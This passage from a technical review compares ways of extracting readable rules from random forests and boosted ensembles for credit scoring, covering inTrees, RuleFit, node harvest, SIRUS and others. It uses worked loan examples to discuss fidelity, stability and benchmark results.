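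Many trimmed rules are still near copies of each other. To remove the redundant ones, inTrees makes a table with one row per loan and one column per rule, containing 1 if the loan meets the rule's conditions and 0 if it doesn't. It grows a new forest on this table and discounts the gain from any column that the forest has not yet used, so a near copy of a chosen rule adds too little gain to be selected. The discount factor is λ₀(1 − γ·l/l*), where l is the number of conditions in the rule, l* is the number in the longest rule in the pool, and λ₀ and γ are settings between 0 and 1. With λ₀ = 1, γ = 0.5 and a longest rule of six conditions, the algorithm multiplies the gain from a two-condition rule by 0.83 and the gain from a six-condition rule by 0.5.

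The last step builds a rule list. inTrees picks the rule with the lowest error, removes the loans it covers, recalculates every rule's error on the remaining loans and repeats. It stops when the best option is a default rule that gives everyone left the most common outcome. Here is the result for the 1,000 loans, using the four leaves of the earlier tree and the trimmed rule as candidates:

| Order | Rule | Loans it decides | Defaults | Error |
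|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilisation 50% or below, a year or more in job: repay | 500 | 14 | 2.8% |
| 2 | Utilisation 50% or below, under a year in job: repay | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 3 | Utilisation above 50%, no missed payment: repay | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| 4 | Utilisation above 50%, missed payment, under a year in job: default | 50 | 31 | 38% |
| 5 | Everyone else: repay | 50 | 9 | 18% |

Only one of the five lines describes a risky borrower. A rule gets the label "default" only if more than half of the loans it covers defaulted, which is rare when nine borrowers in ten repay. The search for low error also puts the repayment rules first. A lender with a 12% cut-off would decline the 300 applicants with utilisation above 50%, but the list predicts repayment for 250 of them. To explain its decisions, the lender would have to score the rules against the forest's approvals and declines instead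 of the repayment records.

The inTrees method removes whole conditions and never changes a threshold, so the remaining thresholds are the same as in the forest. But it can remove a condition that matters a great deal to a few borrowers, because the test measures only average error.

### RuleFit

RuleFit, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, puts the rules into a linear model instead of a list. It takes a rule from every node except the root, including nodes in the middle of a tree, so a tree with t leaves gives 2(t − 1) rules. With 500 trees of six leaves, that makes 5,000 candidates. The model is

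F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + a_K r_K(x)

where r_k(x) is 1 if applicant x meets the conditions of rule k and 0 otherwise. The algorithm chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ_i L(y_i, F(x_i)) + λ Σ_k |a_k|

The first sum measures how badly the model predicts the past outcomes y_i. The second is the lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

The penalty removes some rules entirely by setting their coefficients to zero. In the squared-error case, suppose all other coefficients are fixed and one rule covers n loans whose residuals (outcome minus current prediction) sum to c. Giving the rule a coefficient a reduces the squared error by 2ac − na² and adds a penalty of λ|a|. When a is very small and has the same sign as c, the error falls by about 2|c| per unit of |a| while the penalty rises by λ, so the coefficient stays at zero unless 2|c|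 exceeds λ. If it does, the best coefficient has size (|c| − λ/2)/n.

With λ = 10, a rule that covers 50 loans with an average residual of 0.2 has c = 10 and keeps a coefficient of 0.10, half of what it would be without the penalty. A rule that covers 8 loans with an average residual of 0.5 has c = 4, so the penalty removes it, even though its borrowers defaulted far more often than the model predicted. Friedman and Popescu accept that the penalty shrinks the coefficients of narrow rules more, because so few loans define those rules.

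They report that the penalty typically sets 80% to 90% of the coefficients to zero. With 5,000 candidates, that still leaves 500 to 1,000 rules, because analysts usually choose λ for the best predictions rather than for readability. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), a tutorial on RuleFit software, describes the common compromise of taking the simplest model that predicts about as well as the best one. An analyst can also rank the remaining rules by |a|√(s(1 − s)), where a is the rule's coefficient and s is its coverage. A rule with a coefficient of 0.05 and 40% coverage then ranks slightly above one with a coefficient of 0.10 and 5% coverage.

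The coefficients are easy to misread. Suppose a model starts at a 5% probability of default, adds 10 percentage points for utilisation above 50% and 25 for a missed payment, and subtracts 5 if both apply. Borrowers with both have a 35% probability of default, the highest in the model, yet the rule for that combination has a negative coefficient. A complaints handler who saw only that rule would conclude that the combination counts in the applicant's favour.

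RuleFit keeps each rule's conditions as they appear in the trees. Every inner node also yields a candidate rule, so shorter versions of a long rule compete with it, but near duplicates can still be selected together. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) give an example in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* in which four RuleFit rules used cut-offs of 57.95 and 59.20 on the same feature. RuleFit can also include the original features as linear terms. If income enters that way, it has a slope, as in a scorecard, and no threshold.

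### Node harvest

*Node harvest* (Meinshausen, 2010) aims to make predictions that a reader can trace to groups of real cases. Each candidate node predicts the average outcome of the past cases in it, which for loans is the group's default rate. The algorithm chooses non-negative node weights that minimise the squared error of the weighted predictions, subject to the weights of all nodes containing a given past borrower adding up to one.

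Suppose the algorithm gives the nodes "utilisation above 50%" and "utilisation 50% or below" a weight of 0.4 each, and the nodes "missed payment" and "no missed payment" a weight of 0.6 each. Every borrower belongs to one node of each pair, so each borrower's weights add up to one. In the example data, the default rate is 22% for borrowers with utilisation above 50% and 4.9% for the others. If 150 of the 1,000 borrowers missed a payment and 50 of those defaulted, the default rate is 33.3% for borrowers who missed a payment and 5.9% for those who did not.

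| Borrower | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation, missed payment | 0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 33.3% | 28.8% |
| High utilisation, no missed payment | 0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Low utilisation, missed payment | 0.4 × 4.9% + 0.6 × 33.3% | 21.9% |
| Low utilisation, no missed payment | 0.4 × 4.9% + 0.6 × 5.9% | 5.5% |

A loan officer can explain the 28.8% as a weighted average of the default rates of two groups that the applicant belongs to. The weights are never negative, so a high-risk group can't lower the score as it can in RuleFit. However, a prediction can never be more extreme than the default rates of the groups it averages. Borrowers with both features defaulted 40% of the time, and the model can reach that figure only by giving weight to a node that combines the two conditions.

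Meinshausen proves that the average prediction on the training data equals the average outcome. The four groups above contain 100, 200, 50 and 650 borrowers, and their predictions add up to 100 expected defaults, which is the actual number. This prevents the rules from understating overall risk on the training data, but they can still understate it for a particular group.

Most weights are exactly zero, with no penalty to tune. In Meinshausen's example on climate models, 14 of 1,000 candidate nodes remained. An analyst who wants broader groups can cap the sum of the weights at λ, which forces the nodes to contain, on weighted average, at least 1/λ of the cases. The weights of the nodes that contain a new applicant may not add up to one, so the method divides by their sum. It ignores nodes that depend on information the applicant lacks. An applicant with no usable information gets the overall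 default rate, because the node that contains everyone always keeps a tiny weight.

Nodes that use more than two features are usually excluded, so the candidate rules are short. Meinshausen's default procedure grows its own trees, each on a tenth of the data, to make the candidates more varied. This subsampling probably also makes individual cut-offs less stable.

### SIRUS

SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set) is based on the idea that a pattern worth reporting should appear in many trees, but in an ordinary forest almost no rule recurs exactly. For example, if three trees split utilisation at 48.7%, 50.2% and 51.5%, a program that counts identical paths counts them as three different rules.

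According to *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause et al., 2026), SIRUS solves this by growing its own forest and allowing splits only at quantiles, the values that divide the data into equal-sized groups. With ten groups, utilisation has nine possible cut-offs. In the example data, 70% of borrowers have utilisation of 50% or below, so 50% is one of the nine, and the three trees above would all split there. SIRUS then counts how often each path appears across the trees, including paths that end at inner nodes, and keeps those above a minimum frequency. It also removes any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones.

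Each SIRUS rule has one output for loans that meet its conditions and another for the rest, such as "if utilisation is above 50%, 22%; otherwise, 4.9%", so a separate rule for utilisation of 50% or below would be redundant. For a numerical outcome, the model adds a constant to a weighted sum of the outputs, with non-negative weights. For classification, it averages the outputs, which pulls scores towards the middle. A borrower with high utilisation and a missed payment would get (22% + 33.3%)/2, or about 28%, from the two single-condition rules, so a lender could not apply its existing cut-off to SIRUS scores without checking it.

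Short paths recur more often than long ones, since every extra condition is another chance for two trees to differ. Bonasera and Carrizosa found that SIRUS tends to pick rules with very few conditions, and Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that it may omit less frequent structures. In lending, the omitted structures could well be the combinations of conditions that made a forest worth using. SIRUS also takes its cut-offs from quantiles of past applicants' data, so they depend on the pool of applicants as much as on the risk. If the neighbouring quantiles of utilisation are 50% and 66%, and the lender's forest changes its decision at 57%, SIRUS cannot show the 57% cut-off.

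### Choosing rules and their depth together

RuleFit and node harvest choose among complete rules, which becomes a problem when the trees are deep. A rule with seven conditions is hard to read, and a forest of shallow trees may lack the combinations that matter. Liu and colleagues let the optimiser cut each path at any node on the way from the root to the leaf. Every node i of every tree t gets a yes-or-no variable z, which is 1 if a selected rule ends there, and a weight w. With M_i^t as the list of predictions that node i gives for the training cases (the node's average outcome for cases in it, and 0 for the others), the method minimises

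½‖y − Σ M_i^t w_i^t‖² + (1/2γ) Σ (w_i^t)²

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second discourages large weights. The constraints do the selecting:

- If a rule ends at a node, no other rule can end further down the same branch.
- The selected nodes' costs a_i^t must add up to no more than a budget K.
- A node that is not selected has a weight of zero.

If every node counts as 1, K is the maximum number of rules. If a node counts as its depth, K limits the total number of conditions, which favours shorter rules. A node can also count as the number of different features on its path, so that the whole rule set uses fewer features.

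Cutting removes conditions only from the leaf end of a path. The path "utilisation above 50%, missed payment, income below £20,000" can become "utilisation above 50%, missed payment" but not "missed payment, income below £20,000". inTrees can drop a condition from anywhere in the rule. In both cases, the remaining conditions keep the ensemble's thresholds.

On the General Social Survey data, ten rules explained 50% of the variation in household income among new respondents (an R-squared of 0.50), compared with 55% for all 32,000 rules. This is a strong result for so few rules. But income is a continuous outcome, and the optimiser fitted the weights to respondents' actual incomes. The 0.50 therefore measures how well the ten rules predict income, not how closely they follow the ensemble for any one respondent.

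Liu and colleagues present the selected rules as a scorecard, in which each row shows conditions and the amount they add to or subtract from the prediction. In a model of how long patients stay in intensive care, for example, one row adds 1.86 days for patients with more than 21 distinct groups of diagnoses. A credit version would resemble a points system, except that a row could combine several features.

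### What the theory guarantees

There are too many ways to choose ten rules from thousands to check them all, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm finds the best choice. For any given selection, a formula gives the best weights, so the only unknowns are the yes-or-no variables for whether each rule is selected, and the objective is convex in them. The algorithm tries one selection, takes the tangent to the objective there, and uses all the tangents so far as a lower bound on the objective for every selection. It next tries the selection that minimises this bound, and stops when a selection's objective value equals the bound.

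For 20 rules, 1,000 cases and 100 trees of depth 3, the exact method took under two seconds, while two commercial solvers failed to finish in three hours. With 10,000 cases and 500 trees of depth 4, it took almost an hour. A large lender has far more than 10,000 loans, so it would have to use a sample or the faster approximate version. That version optimises one tree at a time and has no guarantee.

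For the exact solution, they prove a limit on the prediction error. Suppose that each outcome is a true value plus random noise with variance σ². When K counts rules, the average squared gap between the selected rules' predictions and the true values is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most

(error of the best possible selection) + σ² · K·D·log(e·n·p)/n

plus smaller terms, where D is the depth of the trees, n the number of cases and p the number of features. The second part is the price of having to find the rules from noisy data. With ten rules, trees of depth 6 and 100 features, it is about 0.09σ² for 10,000 cases and 0.0012σ² for a million, ignoring the constant.

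When K limits the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules, the factor D disappears, but K must be larger to allow the same rules. Ten rules of six conditions need a budget of 60 conditions, and the formula then gives the same 0.09σ². Limiting conditions lowers this value only if shorter rules are enough to describe the borrowers.

The guarantee only compares the selected rules with the best choice of rules from the same ensemble, so it doesn't show that the ensemble's rules are good. The proof assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance, which a yes-or-no outcome such as default does not have. The guarantee also covers accuracy on the training cases, not fidelity to the ensemble. A risk committee could take it as evidence that the selection step loses little accuracy, but a validator would still have to compare the rules with the model for each applicant.

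### One rule per borrower, or at most three

Overlapping rules with weights force the reader to do arithmetic. Bonasera and Carrizosa avoid this with an integer program, an optimisation over whole-number choices, in which exactly one rule applies to each training case. With z_j = 1 if rule j is selected, it maximises

λ Σ φ_j z_j − (1 − λ) Σ ξ_j z_j

subject to the constraints that the selected rules cover each training case exactly once and number at most ℓ. For classification, the loss ξ_j is the number of cases that rule j gets wrong. The stability score φ_j measures how much of the rule recurs elsewhere in the forest. For each other rule, it adds twice the number of shared splits divided by the two rules' combined length, ignoring the direction of the inequality.

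For example, a forest might have three rules, "U at most 50, D at most 35", "U at most 50, D above 35" and "U above 50". The first two share both splits, which gives 2 × 2/4 = 1. Each shares one split with the third, which gives 2 × 1/3 = 0.67. Summing these values for each rule gives scores of 1.67, 1.67 and 1.33. A split at 50 in one tree doesn't match a split at 51 in another, so the score works best for features with few distinct values.

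The method never trims a rule, so each rule keeps the thresholds and length it had in the forest. With hundreds of thousands of loans, the covering constraint may leave the optimiser little choice but to return something close to one whole tree. The leaves of any one tree cover each loan exactly once, so they meet the constraint, but rules from different trees rarely fit together this way. If one rule ends at utilisation of 50% and its neighbour starts above 51%, neither covers a borrower at 50.5%, and that single borrower rules out the pair. In one of Bonasera and Carrizosa's examples, the selected rules did form a complete tree.

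A new applicant can still fall under two rules or none. The proposed remedy is to use the rule that covers more training cases, or the most common outcome if no rule applies. The forest itself can also make the prediction, which seems better in lending because the rules don't explain the decision for an applicant whom none of them covers.

*Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) minimises the number of rules and penalises rules that are imprecise, narrow or long. It allows some overlap between rules, and it constrains accuracy instead of maximising it. By default, accuracy may fall at most one percentage point below the forest's, and the selected rules must cover at least 95% of the cases that the candidate rules cover. Also by default, no case may fall under more than three rules, and at most half may fall under two or more.

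Bank staff can easily discuss these limits, but the accuracy limit is weak when defaults are rare. If a forest is right about 90.8% of loans and 90% of borrowers repay, a rule set that predicts repayment for everyone passes the limit. An earlier filter helps a little because it measures coverage within each class, so a rule for defaulters is judged by the share of defaulters it finds rather than the share of all loans it covers.

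Forest-ORE then looks for alternative rules that use different features but apply to nearly the same cases as a selected rule. A group described by "utilisation above 50%, missed payment" might also fit "three or more cards, under a year at address". Few other methods show that a short rule set could have used some different features. Forest-ORE needs categorical features, so a lender first has to divide income or utilisation into bands, whose edges become the thresholds in its rules.

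### Whose thresholds the rules contain

In their comparison of methods, Mairhöfer and colleagues ran RuleFit, node harvest and SIRUS as surrogates. Each method grew new trees from the original features, using the forest's predictions instead of the observed outcomes, and then selected rules from those trees. inTrees used the forest's own splits but calculated its labels and errors from observed outcomes. The surrogate rules are therefore meant to match the forest's outputs, but they use their own thresholds. inTrees shows the forest's thresholds, but its rule list may not reproduce the forest's predictions.

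Whether the rules come from an existing ensemble depends partly on how an analyst runs the software. *Node harvest* allows candidate rules to be taken from an existing ensemble, and *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) describes RuleFit as decomposing whatever random forest or boosted ensemble it has learned. A bank that reports "RuleFit rules" for its model should therefore report which trees they came from.

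| Method | Trees behind the rules | Thresholds in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| inTrees | The lender's ensemble | Unchanged; any condition may go |
| Liu and colleagues | The lender's ensemble | Unchanged; conditions nearest the leaf go first |
| Bonasera and Carrizosa | The lender's ensemble | Unchanged; no conditions go |
| Forest-ORE | The lender's forest, if it uses banded features | Edges of the bands |
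| RuleFit | New trees or an existing ensemble | Wherever those trees split; none for straight-line terms |
| Node harvest | New trees or an existing ensemble | Wherever those trees split; usually at most two features |
| SIRUS | New trees | Quantiles of the data |

A new tree trained on a forest's decisions can reproduce them almost perfectly and still put a cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose a forest declines everyone with utilisation above 50%, and nobody in the data has utilisation between 48% and 55%. The new tree can split anywhere in that gap without making an error, and many programs would choose the midpoint, 51.5%. Its fidelity on the lender's data would be 100%, but an applicant who paid a card down to 51% because of the rule would be declined again. Rules that reuse the forest's splits can show the actual threshold of 50%.

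The rules reuse the forest's splits, but the forest's decision does not change at every threshold. For example, a selection algorithm could reasonably keep tree A's rule "U at most 60, D above 35: 0.12" as a description of approved applicants, although the three-tree forest declines the applicant with U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18, who meets both conditions.

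## Simulations and benchmarks of how faithful the rules are

Tree A's rule misdescribed an applicant even though it kept the forest's own thresholds. Only tests on many models can show how common such errors are. Earlier comparisons covered either two methods on six data sets or four methods on three simulations. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 methods of summarising a random forest on 11 simulation settings and 67 public data sets.

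For each data set they trained a forest of 500 trees, ran the methods, and compared the results with the forest's on cases held back from training. They repeated each simulation 100 times. For the public data they used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

The researchers ran only six of the 12 methods on yes-or-no outcomes. Two were inTrees and RuleFit, and the other four each produce a single tree:

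- The most representative tree is the tree in the forest whose features, weighted by their position, are closest on average to those of the other trees.
- An artificial representative tree is a new tree that the algorithm builds one split at a time, choosing the split that brings it closest to the forest.
- A surrogate tree is an ordinary single tree fitted to the forest's predictions.
- A conditional inference tree also learns from the forest's predictions, but it chooses features by significance tests and stops when none passes.

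### Measuring agreement

Mairhöfer and colleagues measure fidelity on held-out cases. To measure structural similarity, they compare the summary with each tree in the forest, count the features that only one of the two uses, and divide by the number of features in the data. They then average over the trees, and a lower score means a closer match. Suppose a lender's data has ten features, and one tree uses utilisation, missed payments, income and loan size. A summary whose rules use only utilisation and missed payments differs from that tree on two features, for a score of 0.2. One whose rules use only time in the job and time at the address differs on six, for a score of 0.6.

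This measure doesn't take thresholds into account. Rules that split utilisation at 80% score the same as rules that split it at the forest's own 50%, so the study can't show which of the forest's thresholds the extracted rules keep. The measure also favours the most representative tree, because the algorithm picks that tree for its similarity to the others.

Simulations also let researchers check whether the rules use the right features, because the researchers write the formula that produces the outcomes and so know which features affect them and which are noise. Nobody has a full list of the features that affect default on real loans. If a rule set leaves out time in the job, a benchmark on real loans can't show whether that feature has no effect on default or the rules missed it.

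### Features that matter and features that don't

Three of the simulations had classes as outcomes. One was Deng's team problem, in which ten of 20 players take part in each game and only two of the 20 affect the result. With 100 games to learn from, inTrees and the artificial representative tree used both of those players and none of the other 18. The most representative tree also used both, along with most of the others. The other two simulations involved reading a digit from the seven segments of a display, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. One version added 17 random segments, and inTrees used most of the real segments and none of the random ones.

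The artificial trees were the smallest summaries, with two to five splits. Most other methods used five to nine splits or conditions, and the most representative tree had 25 to 76. A very small tree can miss patterns in the forest, so *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) tests summaries made of several artificial trees. On numerical outcomes, adding trees generally improved fidelity but also gave the reader more to follow.

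inTrees' clean result is not purely good news. The most representative tree is a real tree from the forest, so the noise features in it are ones that the forest uses. A forest grown on 100 games does consult irrelevant players. Rules that leave them out describe the game better and the forest worse. A validator who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on a meaningless feature could look at the inTrees rules, find nothing wrong, and approve a faulty model.

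### Same decisions, different features

In the team problem, RuleFit's predictions matched the forest's more often than any other method's did, but its features matched the forest's poorly. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest, because the summary may make the same predictions from different information.

This can easily happen in lending. Suppose a forest declines every loan above £15,000 and approves the rest, and people with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans. An invented set of 1,000 past applications looks like this:

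| | Income above £30,000 | Income £30,000 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Loan above £15,000 | 285 | 15 |
| Loan £15,000 or below | 15 | 685 |

Some methods try only a few randomly chosen features at each split, and these sometimes include income but not loan size. The resulting rule, "decline if income is above £30,000", agrees with the forest on 285 + 685 = 970 applications. Its fidelity is 97%, yet it omits the only feature the forest uses. A complaints handler who relied on it would tell declined customers that they earned too much, when they only needed to ask for a smaller loan.

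If a forest declines only 5% of applicants, even the summary "approve everyone" has 95% fidelity, and it uses no features at all.

### Results on real data

On the 39 public classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for fidelity, followed by the conditional inference tree and the surrogate tree. This is a little surprising because inTrees labels its rules from observed outcomes, while the other two learn from the forest's predictions. The most representative tree matched the forest's features best, followed by inTrees, and did especially well on data with few features and no strongly correlated numerical ones.

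inTrees had the highest fidelity on the 13 smallest data sets and on the 13 with the most features, while the surrogate tree led on the 13 largest. None of the 39 had more than 5,000 records, so a lender with 200,000 loans is far outside the tested range. If the pattern continued, a surrogate tree would suit that lender better than inTrees, but Mairhöfer and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. An average rank also doesn't show whether the fidelity was 80% or 98%, so lenders have to measure it on their own models.

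The averages are weak evidence about credit. Three of the data sets concern it: credit approval (653 records after cleaning), Australian credit (690) and German credit (1,000). The Australian file is a recoded version of the credit approval file, so only two of the three are independent. Mairhöfer and colleagues don't discuss the credit results separately, except to note that RuleFit failed on one of the ten parts of the credit approval data because that part contained a category missing from the training data. A lender would have the same problem the first time an applicant gave an occupation that wasn't in the training data. The cleaning also merged every category held by fewer than 20% of records into "other", which probably combined most of the loan purposes in the German data.

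### Reproducing the probability instead of the decision

A lender can also build a summary to reproduce the forest's probability of default, a numerical prediction. All 12 methods ran on numerical outcomes. SLIM was the most faithful, with the lowest error on 23 of 28 data sets. It splits the cases into groups and fits a separate additive model to each, much like one scorecard per customer segment.

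Node harvest and SIRUS did well on features. In one simulation, 8 of 100 features affected the outcome, and the methods used these numbers of them in the median run:

| Method | Features that matter (of 8) | Noise features (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |
| Linear model | 8 | 22 |
| Most representative tree | 8 | 92 |

A rule can predict the right class but have the wrong probability attached to it. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) examines RuleCOSI+, which merges the rules of different trees into one short rule list. RuleCOSI+ assigns each rule the default rate of the training cases it covers, so a rule that covers five borrowers who all defaulted gets a 100% probability of default. The Laplace estimate, a common correction, adds one case to each class and gives (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Searching through thousands of candidate rules makes the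 problem worse, because the search tends to pick rules whose default rates are extreme by chance.

Obregon built smoothed probabilities into the search and tested the new version on 23 data sets. For random forests, it reduced log-loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, by a median of 72%. The number of rules fell by 39%, and the tests showed no difference in how well the rules predicted classes. A lender that checked only the classes would have missed the earlier version's poor probabilities, which matter when it changes its cut-off.

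### Limits of the comparison

Mairhöfer and colleagues did not run SIRUS or node harvest on classification tasks. The SIRUS software needs a two-class outcome coded as numbers, which only three data sets had, and the node harvest software handles only numerical outcomes. These two methods, among the best at matching a forest's features, therefore remain untested on approve-or-decline decisions. Node harvest also failed completely on 15 of the 28 numerical data sets.

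To keep the summaries comparable, the study required every leaf of most tree methods to hold at least 10% of the training cases, and aimed for a similar size in inTrees and RuleFit. A tree under this limit can't single out a risky group that makes up 5% of borrowers. The study mostly used recommended or default settings, and its authors accept that tuning could change the rankings.

The depth of the forests' trees is unclear. Mairhöfer and colleagues report a minimum node size of 10% of the training cases but also describe the trees as unconstrained. In one simulation, the most representative tree had 671 splits for 5,000 training cases, or about seven cases per leaf, which suggests deep trees. Deep trees are harder to summarise, so their depth affects how far the results apply to the shallow trees used in gradient boosting.

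Counting conditions also understates the work of reading a rule list, because a reader who reaches the third rule has already checked the first two. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes adding up the conditions from the top of the list down to each rule and weighting each total by the share of cases that rule decides. For the five-line inTrees list in the earlier example, this gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.05 × 9 = 3.9 conditions per borrower, compared with two for the four-leaf tree. In tests on ten data sets, including German and Australian credit, RuleCOSI+ often produced the fewest rules but did worse on this measure than ordinary single trees.

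Practical problems may matter as much to a bank. CRAN, R's main package archive, removed the inTrees and SIRUS packages in January 2026 and the node harvest package in 2022, after their maintainers did not fix faults. Mairhöfer and colleagues used archived copies and had to adapt the inTrees code to their forests. RuleFit did not finish within 24 hours on either of the two data sets with more than 500,000 records, and many retail portfolios are at least that large.

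### Whether the rules stay the same on new data

Lenders rebuild their models as new loans come in. If the rules change each time although the risk of the borrowers hasn't, the reasons that customers get depend partly on which loans happened to be in the sample. Mairhöfer and colleagues leave the stability of explanations to future work, but the developers of SIRUS made it their main aim. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, measure the stability of two rule sets A and B as

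2 × (number of rules in both) / (number of rules in A + number of rules in B)

This is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. Two sets of 20 rules with 13 in common score 26/40, or 0.65. Bénard and colleagues ran each method on the ten training sets of a ten-fold cross-validation and averaged the score over all pairs. The two credit data sets gave these results:

| Method | German credit: rules | German credit: stability | Credit approval: rules | Credit approval: stability |
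|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 20 | 0.66 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Node harvest | 33 | 0.48 | 27 | 0.23 |
| RuleFit | 33 | 0.24 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Single decision tree | 18 | 0.46 | 5 | 0.52 |

On the German data, about 13 of 20 SIRUS rules recurred from one training set to another, compared with about 8 of 33 RuleFit rules. SIRUS had an AUC of 0.75 on these data, compared with 0.80 for the full forest.

This is a mild test, because any two training sets in a ten-fold cross-validation share eight of their nine folds, or 89% of their records. A third of the SIRUS rules still changed, and more would probably change if the model were rebuilt on a new year's applicants.

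Bénard and colleagues also rounded every continuous feature to its deciles before measuring stability, for all the methods. Without this step the score would be zero for continuous features, because thresholds from two samples almost never match exactly. Exact matching is too strict, since no customer would care about the difference between 50.2% and 50.3%. But matching by decile can be too lenient. SIRUS identifies a threshold by its position among the deciles, so a rule that splits utilisation at the seventh decile counts as the same rule even if that decile is 50% for one year's applicants and 58% for the next. Neither way of matching measures how far the threshold moved, which an applicant paying down a card needs to know.

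Some methods give different rules when rerun on the same data. RuleFit and node harvest grow random trees, and Bénard and colleagues got quite different rule lists from two runs of each. SIRUS keeps adding trees until a repeat run would share about 95% of the rules, which typically takes ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest. A bank can make any method repeatable by fixing its random seed, but a different seed would still have produced different reasons for the bank's decisions.

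Bénard and colleagues also prove that SIRUS settles on one rule set as the data grow. The frequency of a given path across the trees approaches a fixed value, so each rule ends up clearly above or below the minimum frequency, unless its long-run frequency exactly equals the minimum. This is encouraging for lenders with large portfolios, but the proof applies to the forest that SIRUS grows, not to the lender's model.

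### Features that stand in for one another

Correlated features are a common reason for rules to change. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants in the loan-size example received loans and defaulted: 57 of the 285 with a large loan and a high income, 3 of the 15 with only a large loan, 2 of the 15 with only a high income, and 38 of the other 685. Splitting on loan size puts 60 defaults among the 300 larger loans, and splitting on income puts 59 among the 300 higher earners, so the tree chooses loan size. The tree would have chosen income if two of the 1,000 applicants had behaved differently, with one of the three defaulters who had only a large loan repaying and one more borrower with only a high income defaulting.

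Two models can make nearly the same predictions but give different reasons for them. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which two features are perfectly collinear, so each can be calculated exactly from the other. Two equally good models then exist, each using a different feature, and no test of predictions can tell them apart because their predictions are identical. If the features were income and loan size, one model would give customers a reason based on income and the other a reason based on loan size.

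Choosing rules by how often they recur doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a loan-size rule would appear in 30% of trees if income were not in the data. With both features available, a rule on each might be chosen half the time and appear in 15% of trees. If the method keeps only rules that appear in at least 20% of trees, it drops both rules, and the rule set omits something that matters to the lender's decisions.

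Stability can also cost accuracy, though perhaps less than SIRUS suggests. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, choose the rules that fit the data best while requiring that, taken together, they appear often enough across the trees. By varying that requirement, an analyst can see how much accuracy each gain in stability costs. In one example, they built nine rules on each of five random splits of the same data:

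| Method | Rules found in all five splits | Variation explained on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0 | 85% |
| SIRUS | 2 | 74% |
| MOSS | 4 | 83% |

Across 30 data sets, SIRUS was the most stable method and nearly the least accurate. Compared with FIRE, a selection method that aims for accuracy, the stable version of MOSS explained 2% less variation but was almost three times as stable. All 30 data sets had numerical outcomes, so the size of this trade-off for loan approvals is still unknown.

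Steady accuracy doesn't guarantee steady rules either. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) compares 20 trees per data set on software engineering tasks. Better settings made the trees' performance much more consistent but hardly changed how similar the trees were to each other. A lender that checks only accuracy after rebuilding a model could miss changes in the reasons it gives customers.

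## Experiments on loan data

Most experiments on loan data compare how accurately short rule sets, forests and logistic regression predict default. Researchers seldom count how often the rules and the forest agree, so the results are better evidence on whether rules could replace a forest than on whether rules explain one.

### Rules extracted from an ensemble

Dong, Ye and Yang (2021) designed a two-stage method for loan evaluation. The first stage removes redundant conditions from each rule, much as inTrees does. The second optimises the whole rule set for both prediction and readability. A search with two goals normally returns several rule sets, each a different compromise. For example, given hypothetical sets of 8 rules with an AUC of 0.74, 15 rules with an AUC of 0.76 and 15 rules with an AUC of 0.75, such a search would keep the first two and drop the third, because the second predicts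 better with the same number of rules.

On three loan data sets, the extracted rules predicted about as well as the ensemble and were easier to interpret than the results of six other methods. Dong and colleagues suggest that a lender could use the rules to replace the ensemble or to explain it. Their comparison supports replacing the ensemble more than explaining it, since two models can be equally accurate and still decline different applicants.

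In newer experiments on the Australian credit file, Obregon extracted rules from a gradient-boosted ensemble with RuleCOSI+ and with RCProb, a version that smooths each rule's probability. RCProb produced 10.2 rules on average, compared with 19.5 for RuleCOSI+. Its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes, was slightly higher (0.856 against 0.845), so about half of the RuleCOSI+ rules were evidently unnecessary. On another data set, labelled only "credit", three rules were enough for a macro-F1 of 0.99. Default is hardly ever that predictable, so a validator who saw such a score should check for a column that reveals the outcome.

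Even short rules can contain thresholds that are hard to justify. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* presents a RuleCOSI+ list for the German credit data that splits the loan amount at 10,841.5, and its authors remark that a reader can't tell why. The program probably took the midpoint between two neighbouring loan amounts, which would explain why the threshold ends in a half when the data contain only whole amounts. A lender could round the figure to 11,000 for customers, but it would then have to check which applicants had moved to the other side of the threshold.

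Larger data sets seem to be harder to summarise. *Generating Explainable Rule Sets from Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming* (2021) selects rules with a form of logic programming. The rules kept good recall, meaning they found most members of the target class, but other measures could suffer on the larger data sets, including a credit data set. RuleFit, with no limit on the number of rules, matched the forest in most cases.

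### Rules inside a scorecard

*Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2022) introduced penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which adds rules to the scorecard. PLTR grows short trees and, much like RuleFit, puts their rules into a penalised regression alongside the original features.

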